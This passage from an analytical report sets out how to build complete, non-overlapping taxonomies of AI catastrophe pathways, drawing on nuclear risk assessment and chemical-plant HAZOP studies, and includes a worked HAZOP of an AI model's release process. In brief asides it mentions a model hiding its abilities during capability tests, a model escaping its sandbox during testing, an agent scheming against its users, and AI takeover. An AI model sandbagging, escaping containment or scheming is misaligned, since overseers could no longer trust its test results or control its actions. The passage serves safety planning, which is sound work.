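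Their second reply was to add a line to the table, sₙ₊₁, for every scenario not otherwise listed. They concede that this looks like a logical trick, but argue that it replaces an emotional question with the quantitative question of what probability the analyst should give to "other". The analyst always has at least one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario of this kind has happened yet, because if one had, it would be on the list.

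Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of years without an unlisted catastrophe on the estimated rate of such catastrophes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that they happen once in 10 years on average and a 50% chance that they happen once in 1,000 years. The probability of five years without one is about 0.61 at the higher rate (e⁻⁰·⁵) and 0.995 at the lower. After five such years, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.995), or 38%. After 50 such years, it would be under 1%.

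Reactor operators can pool the experience of many similar plants, so they accumulate years without an accident quickly. Capable AI models have been around for only a few years and keep changing, so a lack of accidents with last year's models is little evidence about this year's. With so little relevant experience, the frequency estimate is mostly the analyst's initial guess. The triplet is also incomplete, because Kaplan and Garrick explain how to estimate the frequency of the "other" category but not its damage, and an unimagined AI accident could cause anything from inconvenience to extinction.

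### Eight boxes that are always complete

The "other" category completes a list because every pathway is either on the list or off it. Any yes-or-no question also sorts every pathway into one of two categories, and combining several questions produces something that looks much more like a taxonomy. Three yes-or-no questions about AI catastrophes give 2³ = 8 categories.

| Did a person intend the harm? | Did several AIs take part? | Was it over within a week? | Example |
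|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Attackers send a team of AI agents to shut down hospitals |
| Yes | Yes | No | A dictator uses many AIs to watch and suppress a population for decades |
| Yes | No | Yes | Criminals adapt one released model and black out a country |
| Yes | No | No | A group uses one model to wear down trust in elections until a state fails |
| No | Yes | Yes | Two armies' AIs misread each other and start a war |
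| No | Yes | No | Automated companies use up farmland and water |
| No | No | Yes | An AI that runs a power grid shuts it down in midwinter |
| No | No | No | Governments rely on one AI adviser whose advice slowly gets worse |

Once the three questions are clearly defined, every AI catastrophe falls somewhere in this grid. This was true before the right-hand column was filled in, and someone who had never heard of computer hacking could have drawn the same eight boxes. Three questions as useless as Critch and Russell's one about prime-numbered days would also produce a grid that covers every catastrophe.

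A fast-moving plague that a terrorist designs with one model belongs in the third box along with the blackout, because all three answers are the same for both. But the two have almost no mechanism in common, so testing the model for hacking ability does nothing about the plague, and screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing about the blackout. To be complete in a useful sense, a taxonomy must place every relevant pathway in some *informative* category. A rough test of whether a category is informative is whether its pathways share a safeguard that would not work equally well for everything else.

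Yampolskiy's grid has two stages and four causes. The stages cover every case by logic, because an AI becomes dangerous either before deployment or after it, even though the line between them may be blurred. The causes (on purpose, by mistake, environment, independently) are only a list, which could be missing a fifth. Some of the boxes do well on the safeguard test. For example, vetting staff and having a second person check the code would help against most sabotage before deployment. But another box contains both a program hidden in a signal from space and uploaded animal minds, and it is hard to think of one safeguard against both.

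Critch and Russell's decision tree, TASRA, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its six types are logically exhaustive, and they help show who should act, such as police for criminal weaponization and diplomats for state weaponization. They are less informative about how the harm happens. The "worse than expected" type could contain both the blackout that follows a test understating an AI's hacking ability and the midwinter shutdown by a malfunctioning AI. Better tests of hacking ability would help with the first, and a manual override would help with the second.

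### Whether anyone can show that a list is complete

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the Reactor Safety Study. The committee concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that event trees and fault trees cannot be mathematically complete, even in concept. Any calculation that uses them therefore remains open to revision and to doubt about what it leaves out. In the committee's view, the important question is whether the analysts can show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted".

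The committee doubted that the Reactor Safety Study had met this standard. For example, it was unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study had concluded. The analysts had considered these dangers and dismissed them as minor, and wrongly dismissing a danger is a different error from overlooking it. A taxonomy that records the pathways it excludes, and why, lets readers check whether any were wrongly dismissed.

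The committee nonetheless called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The committee also advised that analysts who lack data can still use the trees to map how accidents unfold, and that they should state the limits of their knowledge without pressure to put numbers on them. Most people who study AI catastrophe lack such data.

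One reply to the problem is to claim only that a list is complete relative to a description of the system. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012) explains how this works using a kind of system diagram devised by Yacov Haimes. Each box in the diagram stands for actions or results that success requires, so it also stands for all the scenarios in which one of them fails. Together, the scenarios from all the boxes form a complete set of risk scenarios.

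The release decision might have four requirements for success: the test measures the model's ability correctly, the testers report the result accurately, the managers follow the threshold, and the safeguards hold. If the process fails, at least one of these requirements has failed. The four kinds of failure overlap because, for example, a bad test and weak safeguards can occur together, and there are 15 possible combinations of one or more failures. Sorting by the requirement that fails first removes the overlap and leaves four categories.

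This kind of completeness is only as good as the description. For example, an escape during testing breaks none of the four requirements. The company can add a fifth, that the model stays in its sandbox, but only after somebody has thought of an escape. Adding "and nothing else goes wrong" would just bring back the "other" category. Still, an outsider can check a claim of relative completeness by reading the description and looking for missing requirements, which is much harder to do with a list that came from judgement alone.

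Another reply is to ask how complete a list has to be for the decision at hand. Planners of nuclear waste stores have had to consider this because some of their analyses look up to a million years ahead. Tosoni and colleagues reviewed 14 safety assessments of these stores from around the world. They distinguish *completeness*, covering everything, from *comprehensiveness*, covering whatever is needed to settle whether the store is safe. They found no agreed interpretation of comprehensiveness. Some analysts defended a handful of scenarios as representative, while others sampled thousands of possible futures by computer.

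They suggest covering every scenario in which some part of the store misses its performance target, because if every part meets its target, no radiation should reach anyone. In their simplified example, a copper waste canister may be under anywhere from 5 to 60 megapascals of pressure. The analyst simulates the highest pressure first and works down. At 40 megapascals, some copper remains. Higher pressure always leaves less copper, so the canister would also survive at 30 megapascals and below, and the analyst can skip those cases.

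AI testers can reason in a similar way. If a model can't break into a system with the best tools and plenty of computing time, it presumably can't do so with less. The inference fails if the model is hiding its ability, because then more computing time might not produce a higher score.

*Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a calculation. The analyst works out a lower and an upper bound on the probability of breaking the safety limit, given all the uncertainties in the model. The repository is safe if the highest probability that regulators would accept lies above both bounds, and unsafe if it lies below both. In either case the scenarios are comprehensive enough. If it lies between the bounds, they are not. The method can be demanding. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni,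 Salo and Zio, 2019) gives an illustration, not a real safety assessment, in which even the narrower of two ranges ran from 3.3% to 86%.

The bounds reflect uncertainty only about the factors included in the model. Tosoni and colleagues had acknowledged in their review that analysts can judge completeness only against what they can conceive. They also noted that a significant factor might be missing because experts look mainly at what they know best, or because members of a group drop ideas that don't fit the others' views.

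Risk analysts call this remaining doubt *completeness uncertainty*. Suppose a model counts an accident whenever one of the events A₁ to Aₛ occurs. If another event, Aₛ₊₁, could also cause the accident and the analyst doesn't know of it, estimating the first *s* probabilities more carefully won't account for it. One remedy is to report, next to each probability, how strong the knowledge behind it is. Readers can then distinguish "one in 10,000, from decades of data" from "one in 10,000, from six months with a system we barely understand." A label of weak knowledge can't identify the missing event, but it gives a decision-maker reason to expect surprises. The label will also go out of date, because a risk analysis has to rest on the knowledge available at the time, as Derbyshire (2026) observes in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*.

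An incomplete list of pathways can show that a release is too dangerous, but showing that a release is safe also requires an argument about what the list omits. Suppose a company will tolerate at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in a year. If the pathways it has listed already add up to at least 1 in 500, the release is too dangerous, and any pathways it has missed can only raise the total. If the listed pathways add up to 1 in 10,000, the company still has to argue that all the unlisted ones together add no more than 9 in 10,000.

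Even the first conclusion depends on the sum being correct. If the company has counted the same futures twice, the correct sum may be 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 500.

### Overlap and one rule of division at a time

Suppose an analyst gives a 3% chance to catastrophes that involve a faulty test, a 2% chance to those that involve commercial pressure, and a 1% chance to those that involve both. The combined chance is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4%, not 5%. Without knowing the overlap, the analyst can only give a range. Three categories with chances of 5%, 4% and 3% have a combined chance between 5%, if the largest contains the other two, and 12%, if no two overlap.

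The error grows when categories are different names for much the same thing. A list might give 3% each to "malicious use", "cyberattack" and "power failure", even though all three figures refer to the same group of attacks on the grid. Adding them up gives a total of 9%, but the risk is 3%.

The usual way to prevent overlap is to divide each category by only one rule. An analyst might first ask whether anyone intended the harm, then divide the intended harms by weapon and the unintended ones by the first step that failed. The two branches can use different rules because no pathway is in both. Listing "intended harm" and "cyberattack" at the same level creates overlap, because the first is defined by motive and the second by means.

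TASRA follows the rule strictly, but loses information by doing so. Its tree has five yes-or-no questions, which have 32 possible sets of answers. Because the tree stops at the first "no", the 16 sets that begin with "no" all go to Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Many of these make little sense, since it is odd to ask what the creators expected when there was no accountable creator, but some are real possibilities. If a state attacks its neighbour with a technology that no unified group created, the case is Type 1 and cannot also be Type 6, state weaponization. The types don't overlap because the order of the questions determines which fact about a pathway the classification records.

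### When harms cause a catastrophe together

Bales's polycrisis model is a more serious problem for disjoint categories. In this model, AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than their sum, and the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

In the main mechanism Bales proposes, some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Responding to frequent attacks uses up money and attention, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may have less reason to address these harms. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. These effects can also reinforce one another. For example, disinformation can damage the economy, people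 who lose their jobs can become alienated, and alienated people are easier to mislead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe takes 100 units of harm. Cyberattacks alone would do 30, unemployment 25 and disinformation 20. These add up to 75, but the three do 120 when they occur together, and removing any one would bring the total below 100. If an analyst checks each category separately, they will find no catastrophe. If they instead ask whether the catastrophe would have happened without each harm, the answer is "no" all three times, and they may count the same catastrophe three times.

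The interaction also undermines two of the shortcuts above. The Lewis committee was willing to omit small contributions, and the waste planners skip scenarios that are safe by themselves. Both shortcuts are reasonable when contributions add up, but in this example the three harms interact, and each looks small enough to drop when considered by itself.

A partition can in principle handle futures with several harms, for example by giving futures with both cyberattacks and disinformation their own category. Problems arise from treating a division of harms as a division of futures. Bales discusses seven harms: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and lower wages, and concentration of wealth and power. Each may be present or absent, so there are 2⁷ = 128 kinds of future. One has no harms, seven have exactly one, and the other 120, which the polycrisis model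 is about, have two or more. That is too many categories to analyse individually in practice, and they still ignore how severe each harm is and which came first.

It is unclear how much weight to give the model. Bales argues only that it is plausible enough to deserve more work, and deliberately focuses on futures that go badly. Bales mentions but sets aside interactions that reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Nobody has measured the interactions, but even modest ones affect familiar categories. Bales points out that an AI takeover becomes easier in a society where AIs already make most of the important decisions and people can't agree on a response. The probability an analyst assigns to "AI takeover" therefore depends on what happens in the other categories.

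### One category or several labels

A taxonomy can assign each pathway to a single category, as the MIT AI Risk Repository does by filing each risk under its most relevant domain, or record several attributes of each pathway separately, as Chin does with seven dimensions.

Forcing each pathway into a single category makes the totals add up and lets one person be in charge of each pathway, so nobody can assume that someone else is dealing with it. But the rule for breaking ties needs to be explicit. Two people can apply "whichever requirement failed first" and argue about the result, whereas "most relevant" lets the coder choose among several categories when a pathway mixes a bad test, commercial pressure and a criminal gang. Exclusivity works worst for a polycrisis, because any single category hides the other harms that were necessary for the catastrophe.

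With separate attributes, the release pathway can have "faulty test" as its first failure, "criminals" as its attackers and "power failure" as its harm. Each attribute partitions the pathways by its own rule, so the counts within one attribute still sum to the total number of pathways. Adding counts across attributes would count the same pathway several times. Separate attributes also give coders more work and more judgements on which they can disagree. Some of that work may be wasted, because if two attributes nearly always occur together, recording both gives little more information than recording one.

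Attributes seem the better choice for most purposes, as long as the analyst counts pathways and not labels. The company with ten pathways to a disastrous power failure could keep a table with one row per pathway and a yes-or-no column for each cause. The heads of testing and management would each see all six rows that concern them, and the table would still have ten rows. If the company needed exclusive categories for a budget, it could get them by applying the "first failure" rule to the same table. If it had recorded only one cause per pathway, it could not recover the others from the table.

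## Guidewords and deviations: how HAZOP works and how it could be applied to AI

HAZOP is a method for finding the pathways to list in a table. A team uses guidewords such as NO, MORE and LATE to think of ways each part of a system could depart from its purpose. Engineers developed HAZOP for chemical plants, but a team could study an AI company's release process in much the same way.

### Origins at ICI

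HAZOP began in the 1960s at ICI, a British chemical company that was scaling up its plants quickly and having trouble with them. According to Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018), one new plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. In 1964 ICI's engineers applied *method study*, a technique for improving work by questioning each step, to the design of a phenol plant. They first asked what the alternatives to each step were, and later how each step could deviate from the plan. ICI tried out the finished method on a boiler plant in 1968. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide to it in 1977, and offshore oil companies adopted the method around the same time. The current international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), which replaced the 2001 first edition.

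ICI designed the method for large plants that run steadily for months. But many chemicals are made in batches, one step after another. Crawley writes that in the 1980s teams often studied batch plants as if they ran continuously, and so overlooked some of what could happen. Each step in a batch process needs its own analysis, with guidewords that suit it. AI development resembles a batch process, because a company makes one version of a model at a time and the order of the steps matters.

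Crawley also gives an example from 1984, when a team studied the drilling operations planned for the Clyde oil platform. The design included a two-way diverter, a device that vents pockets of high-pressure gas near the surface before they can blow out under the rig. While discussing the guideword AS WELL AS, the team realised that the diverter was unreliable and would erode at its bends, and the platform got a simpler one. The study also drew attention to a liquid seal in the equipment that separates gas from drilling mud, and the designers made the seal deeper. On the Deepwater Horizon rig, gas later blew through the equivalent seal and into the drilling area. Crawley thinks both Clyde changes could have reduced the damage there, though this is one engineer's judgement in hindsight.

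### Nodes, intentions and guidewords

A HAZOP team divides a system into parts called *nodes*. In a plant, a node is usually a length of pipe or a vessel. IEC's standard advises using smaller nodes where the system is complex or the risk is high, and allows nodes that are not physical, such as a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract.

For each node, the team states the *design intent*, the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies. It then picks the features that matter, called *parameters*, such as flow, temperature and pressure. Primatech, a consultancy that trains HAZOP leaders, sums up the next step as "Guideword + Parameter = Deviation". NO plus flow gives "no flow", and MORE plus pressure gives "high pressure".

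Seven guidewords are standard, and IEC adds others for clock time and order. The invented examples below use a tank that should fill with petrol from a pipeline.

| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intent happens | No petrol arrives |
| MORE | Too much of something | Petrol flows in too fast |
| LESS | Too little of something | Petrol flows in too slowly |
| AS WELL AS | The intent happens, and so does something else | Water comes in with the petrol |
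| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | The petrol lacks one of its additives |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Petrol flows back into the pipeline |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | Diesel arrives |
| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Pumping starts an hour ahead of schedule |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Pumping stops an hour behind schedule |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | Pumping starts before staff have checked the tank |
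| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | Staff test the overflow switch after filling the tank |

Some combinations make no sense, such as NO temperature, and others need interpretation. "As well as flow" can refer to anything else that could happen while a liquid is flowing. Primatech's examples include a chemical reaction and foaming, so one combination can yield several deviations. Different combinations can also yield the same deviation, since "other than flow" can mean a chemical reaction too.

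### What the team does

New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a typical meeting. About five to eight people attend, including engineers, managers and the staff who run the plant. The chair has led such studies before and does not work for the operator. The process designer explains what one pipe is for and how it should behave, and someone marks the pipe on the plant's diagram with a dotted line. The chair then takes the team through the guidewords one at a time. For MORE flow, for example, the team asks:

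1. Could there be more flow, and what would cause it?
2. Would it be dangerous, or stop the plant from running well?
3. Would the operator know about it?
4. What change to the plant or its procedures would prevent it or limit the damage?

If the existing safeguards are good enough, the team moves on. If not, the secretary records the problem and the name of the person who has to deal with it. The team's job is to find problems, and the guidelines advise it to leave difficult solutions for later. When the team has used every guideword, someone fills in the dotted line and the designer explains the next pipe. After the last pipe in a section, the team reviews the section as a whole.

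The quality of a HAZOP depends a good deal on the team. Crawley advises the chair to stimulate discussion without supplying answers, even if the chair has seen the same fault elsewhere, and to watch for a raised eyebrow or an "errr!" from someone too shy to disagree. A whole team can become mentally exhausted in less than five minutes, and Crawley advises stopping when that happens, even in the middle of a node. Primatech recommends including a senior engineer who has never worked on the process, because people who all know it well may share the same assumptions.

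Beginners often confuse deviations with their causes and consequences. Primatech gives the example of replacing a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction. Applying the guideword REVERSE should give the deviation "someone installs the valve backwards". "Improper maintenance" is a cause of that deviation, and an obstructed pipe is one of its consequences. Lists of AI risks that put "commercial pressure", "cyberattack" and "power failure" side by side mix these categories in the same way. A HAZOP worksheet reduces the confusion by giving causes, deviations and consequences separate columns.

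### One row from a real plant

*Fluid property reasoning in knowledge-based hazard identification* (Heino, 1999) reproduces part of a worksheet from February 1983. The worksheet is for a plant that evaporated water from black liquor, a by-product of making wood pulp, and burned the concentrated "strong liquor" in a boiler. This row is about the flow of strong liquor from an evaporation unit to a tank.

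| Deviation | Potential cause | Consequence | Action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High flow | The valve on the pump's wash-water line leaks, or someone has left it open | Water enters the strong liquor line and dilutes the liquor | Replace the fixed water pipes with hoses that staff attach when needed |

The action removes the cause. If no water pipe is permanently connected, a leaking valve can't let water in.

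The team recorded four more causes of high flow, all of which would also dilute the liquor: someone leaving another valve open, valves leaking in either of two places, and a set of automatic valves operating wrongly during washing. Water in the liquor is arguably a change of composition, which belongs under AS WELL AS, but the team found the problem while considering high flow. The worksheet has no column for safeguards, which later guidelines require teams to consider.

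### A closed list with open ends

Heino reports an argument for HAZOP that Parmar and Lees made in 1987, when they chose it as the model for a computer program that would search for hazards. They considered completeness the most important quality in such a method. Some methods start with a fixed list of harms and work back to the causes, and others start with a fixed list of causes and work forward. Either way, the analyst misses whatever isn't on the starting list. A HAZOP team starts in the middle, with a fixed list of deviations, and can add any cause or consequence it thinks of. In the pulp example, "high flow" was on the list from the start, but nobody had to list leaking wash-water valves in advance.

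Starting from a deviation, such as "the test results arrive late", has an advantage over starting from a fixed list of AI harms, such as "cyberattack" and "bioweapon". An analyst with the list will find ways to reach the harms on it, but the deviation could also lead to outcomes the list leaves out.

However, the set of deviations is closed only after the team has chosen its parameters, and IEC calls that choice partly subjective. Primatech claims that guidewords can generate any conceivable deviation from the design intent, but warns that teams will miss scenarios if they describe the intent incompletely. It says many teams just pick parameters from a checklist.

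The claim that guidewords cover every deviation also means less than it seems to, because two of them are catch-alls. OTHER THAN covers anything that happens instead of what was intended, and AS WELL AS covers anything that happens in addition to it. Together they work much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for all unlisted scenarios. A team that writes "something else happens" next to OTHER THAN has covered every possibility but learned nothing, so the guideword helps only when someone on the team can say what else might happen.

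### Guidewords for a release decision

The following exercise is an invented illustration, and a real study would need a team and a company's actual procedures. The exercise continues the example of a company that tests whether its new model can break into well-protected systems, and divides the model's development into five nodes. IEC suggests that it may help to describe a part by what goes in, what happens to it and what comes out, which gives three parameters per node.

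| Node | Input | Activity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text and code from many sources | Staff remove dangerous or faulty material | A training set |
| Training | The training set | Engineers train the model | A saved version of the model |
| Capability tests | The saved version | Testers run it on hacking tasks in a sandbox | A report with a score |
| Release decision | The report | Managers compare the score with the threshold | A decision about release and safeguards |
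| Monitoring after release | Records of how people use the model | Staff look for attacks and unexpected abilities | Warnings, new safeguards or withdrawal |

The table below covers one parameter, the input to the release decision. The design intent is that the managers receive a complete and checked report of the test results for the exact version they plan to release, before anyone uses that version outside the tests.

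| Guideword | Deviation | A possible cause | What could follow | A possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Managers get no results | Staff treat the new version as a minor update | Nobody knows how well the released model can hack | Block the release of any version without a report |
| MORE | Managers get more results than they can read | Automatic tests produce thousands of pages | They miss the one alarming result | Put every result near the threshold on the first page |
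| LESS | The results come from too few attempts at each task | Testers ran short of computing time | The score understates the model's ability | Set a minimum number of attempts |
| AS WELL AS | A forecast of lost sales arrives with the results | One meeting covers both safety and sales | Managers read a borderline score generously | Decide on safety before discussing sales |
| PART OF | The report leaves out some planned tests | The tests crashed and the summary ignores them | Managers assume that the model did badly on them | List every planned test and whether it ran |
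| REVERSE | The decision shapes the results | The company has already announced a release date | Testers drop the tasks that the model does best | Fix the tasks before testing starts |
| OTHER THAN | The results belong to another version | Engineers trained the model further after the tests | The released version is more capable than the tested one | Check that the tested file and the released file are identical |
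| EARLY | Testers finish months before the release | The launch slips | Better hacking tools appear and the score is out of date | Give every report an expiry date |
| LATE | Tests finish after internal use began | Tests overran, but staff started using the model on the planned day | A model with unknown abilities is working inside the company's systems | Make internal use depend on the report, not the date |
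| BEFORE | Managers get the results before anyone checks them | A deadline is close | They act on a scoring error | Require a reviewer's signature |
| AFTER | Managers get the results after approving the release | Testing and approval run in parallel | Customers have the model by the time managers learn the score | Require the score on the approval form |

The New South Wales questions apply to any of these rows, including OTHER THAN. Companies often adjust a model until shortly before its release, so the released version may differ from the tested one. This is dangerous if the extra training made the model better at hacking. The managers probably wouldn't notice, because both versions may have the same name and the report looks complete. Comparing the two files would take a few seconds, so this action is easy to recommend. If engineers have to change the model after the tests, the company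 also needs a rule about how large a change requires new tests.

With LATE, the harm can begin without any release. The model that escaped its sandbox at OpenAI in August 2026 would belong at another node. If a team applied AS WELL AS to the capability tests, it would ask what else the model might do while attempting its tasks, and one answer is that it might leave the sandbox. That answer is easy to see now that an escape has happened, but a team might not have thought of it in 2024.

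### The effort involved

Five nodes with three parameters each and 11 guidewords give 165 prompts, of which the table above answers 11. Primatech estimates that a large or complex node takes four to six hours or more. At that rate, the five nodes would take 20 to 30 hours, or about 7 to 11 minutes per prompt, and a team of six would spend a total of 120 to 180 person-hours in meetings. A company that can afford to train a leading AI model can afford that. But it may release several models in a month, and IEC says that teams should review existing studies at regular intervals to see whether the design intent or the hazards have changed. Repeating the full study for every version would be difficult, so a company might do it once for the procedure and then study only what had changed.

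The number of prompts grows quickly as the description becomes more detailed. Another parameter at every node would add 55 prompts and another node would add 33. Leaving out meaningless combinations saves some time. Crawley recommends agreeing beforehand on which combinations are realistic, although this is harder to judge for an unfamiliar system.

The larger difficulty is that a HAZOP team considers deviations one at a time, whereas serious accidents often require several. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck and the switch failed. The 165 prompts form 13,530 pairs, and a team that spent ten minutes on each would need 2,255 hours. Primatech recommends adding "global nodes" that represent the whole process, so that the team at least considers failures that start in different places. In the AI example, a global node might lead the team to consider a month when a rushed launch both shortens the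 tests and takes staff away from monitoring.

### From deviations to categories

A worksheet isn't a taxonomy yet, because its rows follow the order of the guidewords. A reader who wants to know what to fix would have to read all 11. They can be grouped by going through a short series of questions and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Did anyone start using or approve the model without a checked report?
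2. Did the report lack results that it should have contained?
3. Did the results describe a different version or outdated conditions?
4. Did the managers misjudge a sound report?

| Category | Guidewords | A safeguard for the whole category |
|---|---|---|
| No checked report in time | NO, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER | A technical lock on the model until a reviewer signs the report |
| Incomplete results | LESS, PART OF, REVERSE | A list of tasks and attempts, fixed in advance, with a result for each |
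| Results that no longer apply | OTHER THAN, EARLY | A check of the version and the date on the day of release |
| A sound report, badly used | MORE, AS WELL AS | A one-page safety summary that managers consider separately |

The categories don't overlap, because each pathway stops at one question. They also pass the rough test for informative categories, since each has a safeguard that would do little against the other three. But they are complete only for deviations from the stated intent for one parameter. If managers understand a bad score and release the model anyway, they have received the right input, so the case fits none of the four categories. A team would find it by applying NO to the node's activity, which is comparing the score with the threshold.

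Using all five nodes would create a new overlap. The report is both the output of the capability tests and the input to the release decision, so a missing page could appear under both nodes. One solution is to record each problem only at the node where it first arises, which is how the "first failure" rule kept categories apart in the earlier examples.

Suppose one of the company's managers had instead written an ad hoc list of five worries: the test understates the model's ability, managers give in to commercial pressure, the model hides what it can do, a thief copies it, and employees are afraid to speak up. The first corresponds to LESS, and the second to AS WELL AS and REVERSE. The other eight deviations in the worksheet are not on the list. Most of them are dull, and few people imagining an AI catastrophe would think of, for example, a report about the wrong file.

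The manager's last three worries are also missing from the worksheet. A full study might reach two of them at other nodes. Applying AS WELL AS to the output of training could lead the team to consider that a thief, as well as the company, gets a copy of the model. Applying OTHER THAN to the output of the tests could lead them to consider a score that measures what the model chose to show. The remaining worry, fear of speaking up, could cause several deviations, but it would appear in the worksheet only if somebody in the meeting was willing to mention it.

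Both lists are invented, so the comparison can't show which method finds more. It does show that a longer list may be less varied than it seems. Ten of the 11 deviations lead to the same event, the release of a dangerous model with safeguards that are too weak, so they would add nothing new to a taxonomy based on harm. A HAZOP also doesn't rank what it finds. Heino notes that because the method is purely qualitative, the results usually include minor problems along with severe ones.

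### Guidewords outside chemical plants

The most thorough published use of guidewords on AI is *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015). It applied the method to computer vision, the software that lets cars and robots interpret camera images, to work out which difficult situations a collection of test images should include. The paper described vision as a flow of information from light sources, through air or another medium, to objects, a camera and then a program. Anything that caused a loss of information counted as a hazard, so the word covered glare on a shiny surface as well as much more serious problems.

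Zendel, Murschitz, Humenberger and their colleagues divided this flow into seven nodes with 52 parameters and applied 17 guidewords to each parameter, which gave 884 combinations. The work took the nine experts a year. At least three of them worked on each node and compared their answers. Some combinations produced several entries, and the final checklist had 947. They assigned each hazard to the place where it first occurred, which avoids the double counting described above.

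The researchers then tested the checklist on stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance from two images. Six experts judged that 289 of the entries applied and looked for those hazards in three popular collections of test images. The best collection contained 76 of them, or 26%, and the worst contained 34, or 12%. The researchers also ran six stereo programs on the images. For every program and every collection, the error rate in the areas marked as hazardous was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate in the images as a whole. In a follow-up with nine programs, Zendel et al. (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, again found that images containing listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

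These results are good evidence that the listed hazards are real. They provide little evidence about hazards that the experts failed to list, since nobody marked those. Computer vision also suits the method unusually well, because anyone can photograph a shiny surface and count the program's mistakes. A company can't carry out disastrous releases repeatedly to see which deviations caused them.

*Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) extends HAZOP into X-HAZOP, a family of techniques that apply guidewords to people and processes as well as machines. One of them, EHAZOP, is used to find ethical hazards, and measures deviations from what users expect rather than from what the designer intended. For example, a team might ask what would happen if a robot had MORE autonomy than its user expected.

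Five people tried EHAZOP on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen and a directed gaze. The guideword MORE led them to identify loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence as hazards. OPPOSITE led them to hazards including deception and loss of trust. They ran out of time before using every guideword, but two of the hazards they found, including the erosion of confidence, do not appear in the usual lists. Participants thought they would have missed some of the hazards without the method, and that the discussion after each guideword was the most useful part.

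Menon and Rainer call the workshops a proof of concept. No second group brainstormed about the same robot without guidewords, so the extra hazards may have come from having five people with different backgrounds discuss it together. In two other workshops, 11 writers used a related technique to criticise one another's fiction, and most found it creatively helpful. That suggests guidewords can stimulate ideas, as ICI intended, but it is not evidence that those ideas include the most dangerous hazards.

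Work on language models has not got as far. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among many strategies that builders of language-model systems could borrow from other fields. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, how to check whether the person who approves an AI system understands the decision. They devised tests of that person's ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, but nobody has taken them yet. In one of their trial scenarios, a fictional robot maker wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work next to people, and the danger is that the agent schemes against its users.

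Their idea fills a gap in the release example. All 11 rows concern what reaches the managers, but a manager can receive a perfect report on time and still not understand it. "The managers understand the report" could be another parameter of the same node, especially now that an AI may have written the report.

### Harm without a deviation

HAZOP rests on the assumption, stated by Heino, that a system is safe as long as all its parameters are in their normal state or another accepted one. Equipment failures, human errors and outside threats all show up as changes in these parameters. The assumption is reasonable for a petrol tank because engineers know which levels and pressures are safe.

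In the release example, suppose that the testers measure the model's ability correctly, the report arrives on time, and the score is just below the threshold. The company releases the model with ordinary safeguards, as planned. If the threshold was too high, criminals can still use the model to black out a country, and a HAZOP of the procedure would have found no deviation. IEC presents HAZOP as an addition to sound design based on codes of practice, not a substitute for it. Chemical engineers have such codes, but for the most advanced AI, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* considers it still unclear which hazardous events developers should be identifying.

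Misuse often involves a model that works well. A model that writes good attack code for a criminal is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do. If they narrow the intent to "follows instructions for permitted purposes", complying with the criminal's request becomes a deviation, but nobody can list every permitted purpose of a general model. *ARGOS* (2026) raises this problem for robots that take spoken or written commands. Hazard analyses usually start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but these robots do whatever tasks their users ask for.

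Competition is harder to describe as a deviation, because it can change the design intent. If a company shortens its tests from eight weeks to two because a rival did, its managers will approve a new schedule, and a two-week test will then match the intent. In Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control, every business that replaces its workers with AI gets the cheaper labour it wanted, and their combined success causes the disaster.

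The best reply to the objection is to draw the system more widely. Nothing in the method limits it to machines. IEC's worked examples include emergency planning and the procedure for sounding a train's horn in a yard, and Menon and Rainer include people and processes. A team could add three nodes to the AI example:

| Added node | Intent | Guideword | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | People use it for lawful work | OTHER THAN | Criminals use it to attack the power grid |
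| Rival developers | Each keeps to its threshold, whatever the others do | LESS | Each lowers its standards to match the others |
| Reliance on AI | People can overrule AI systems and do without them | PART OF | People may still overrule the systems but no longer have the skills to do without them |

The last row is a fairly specific version of gradual loss of control, and it suggests measuring how many people could still run a hospital or a power grid by hand. So the wider study can produce useful results. With the same three parameters and 11 guidewords, the new nodes add 99 prompts, for a total of 264.

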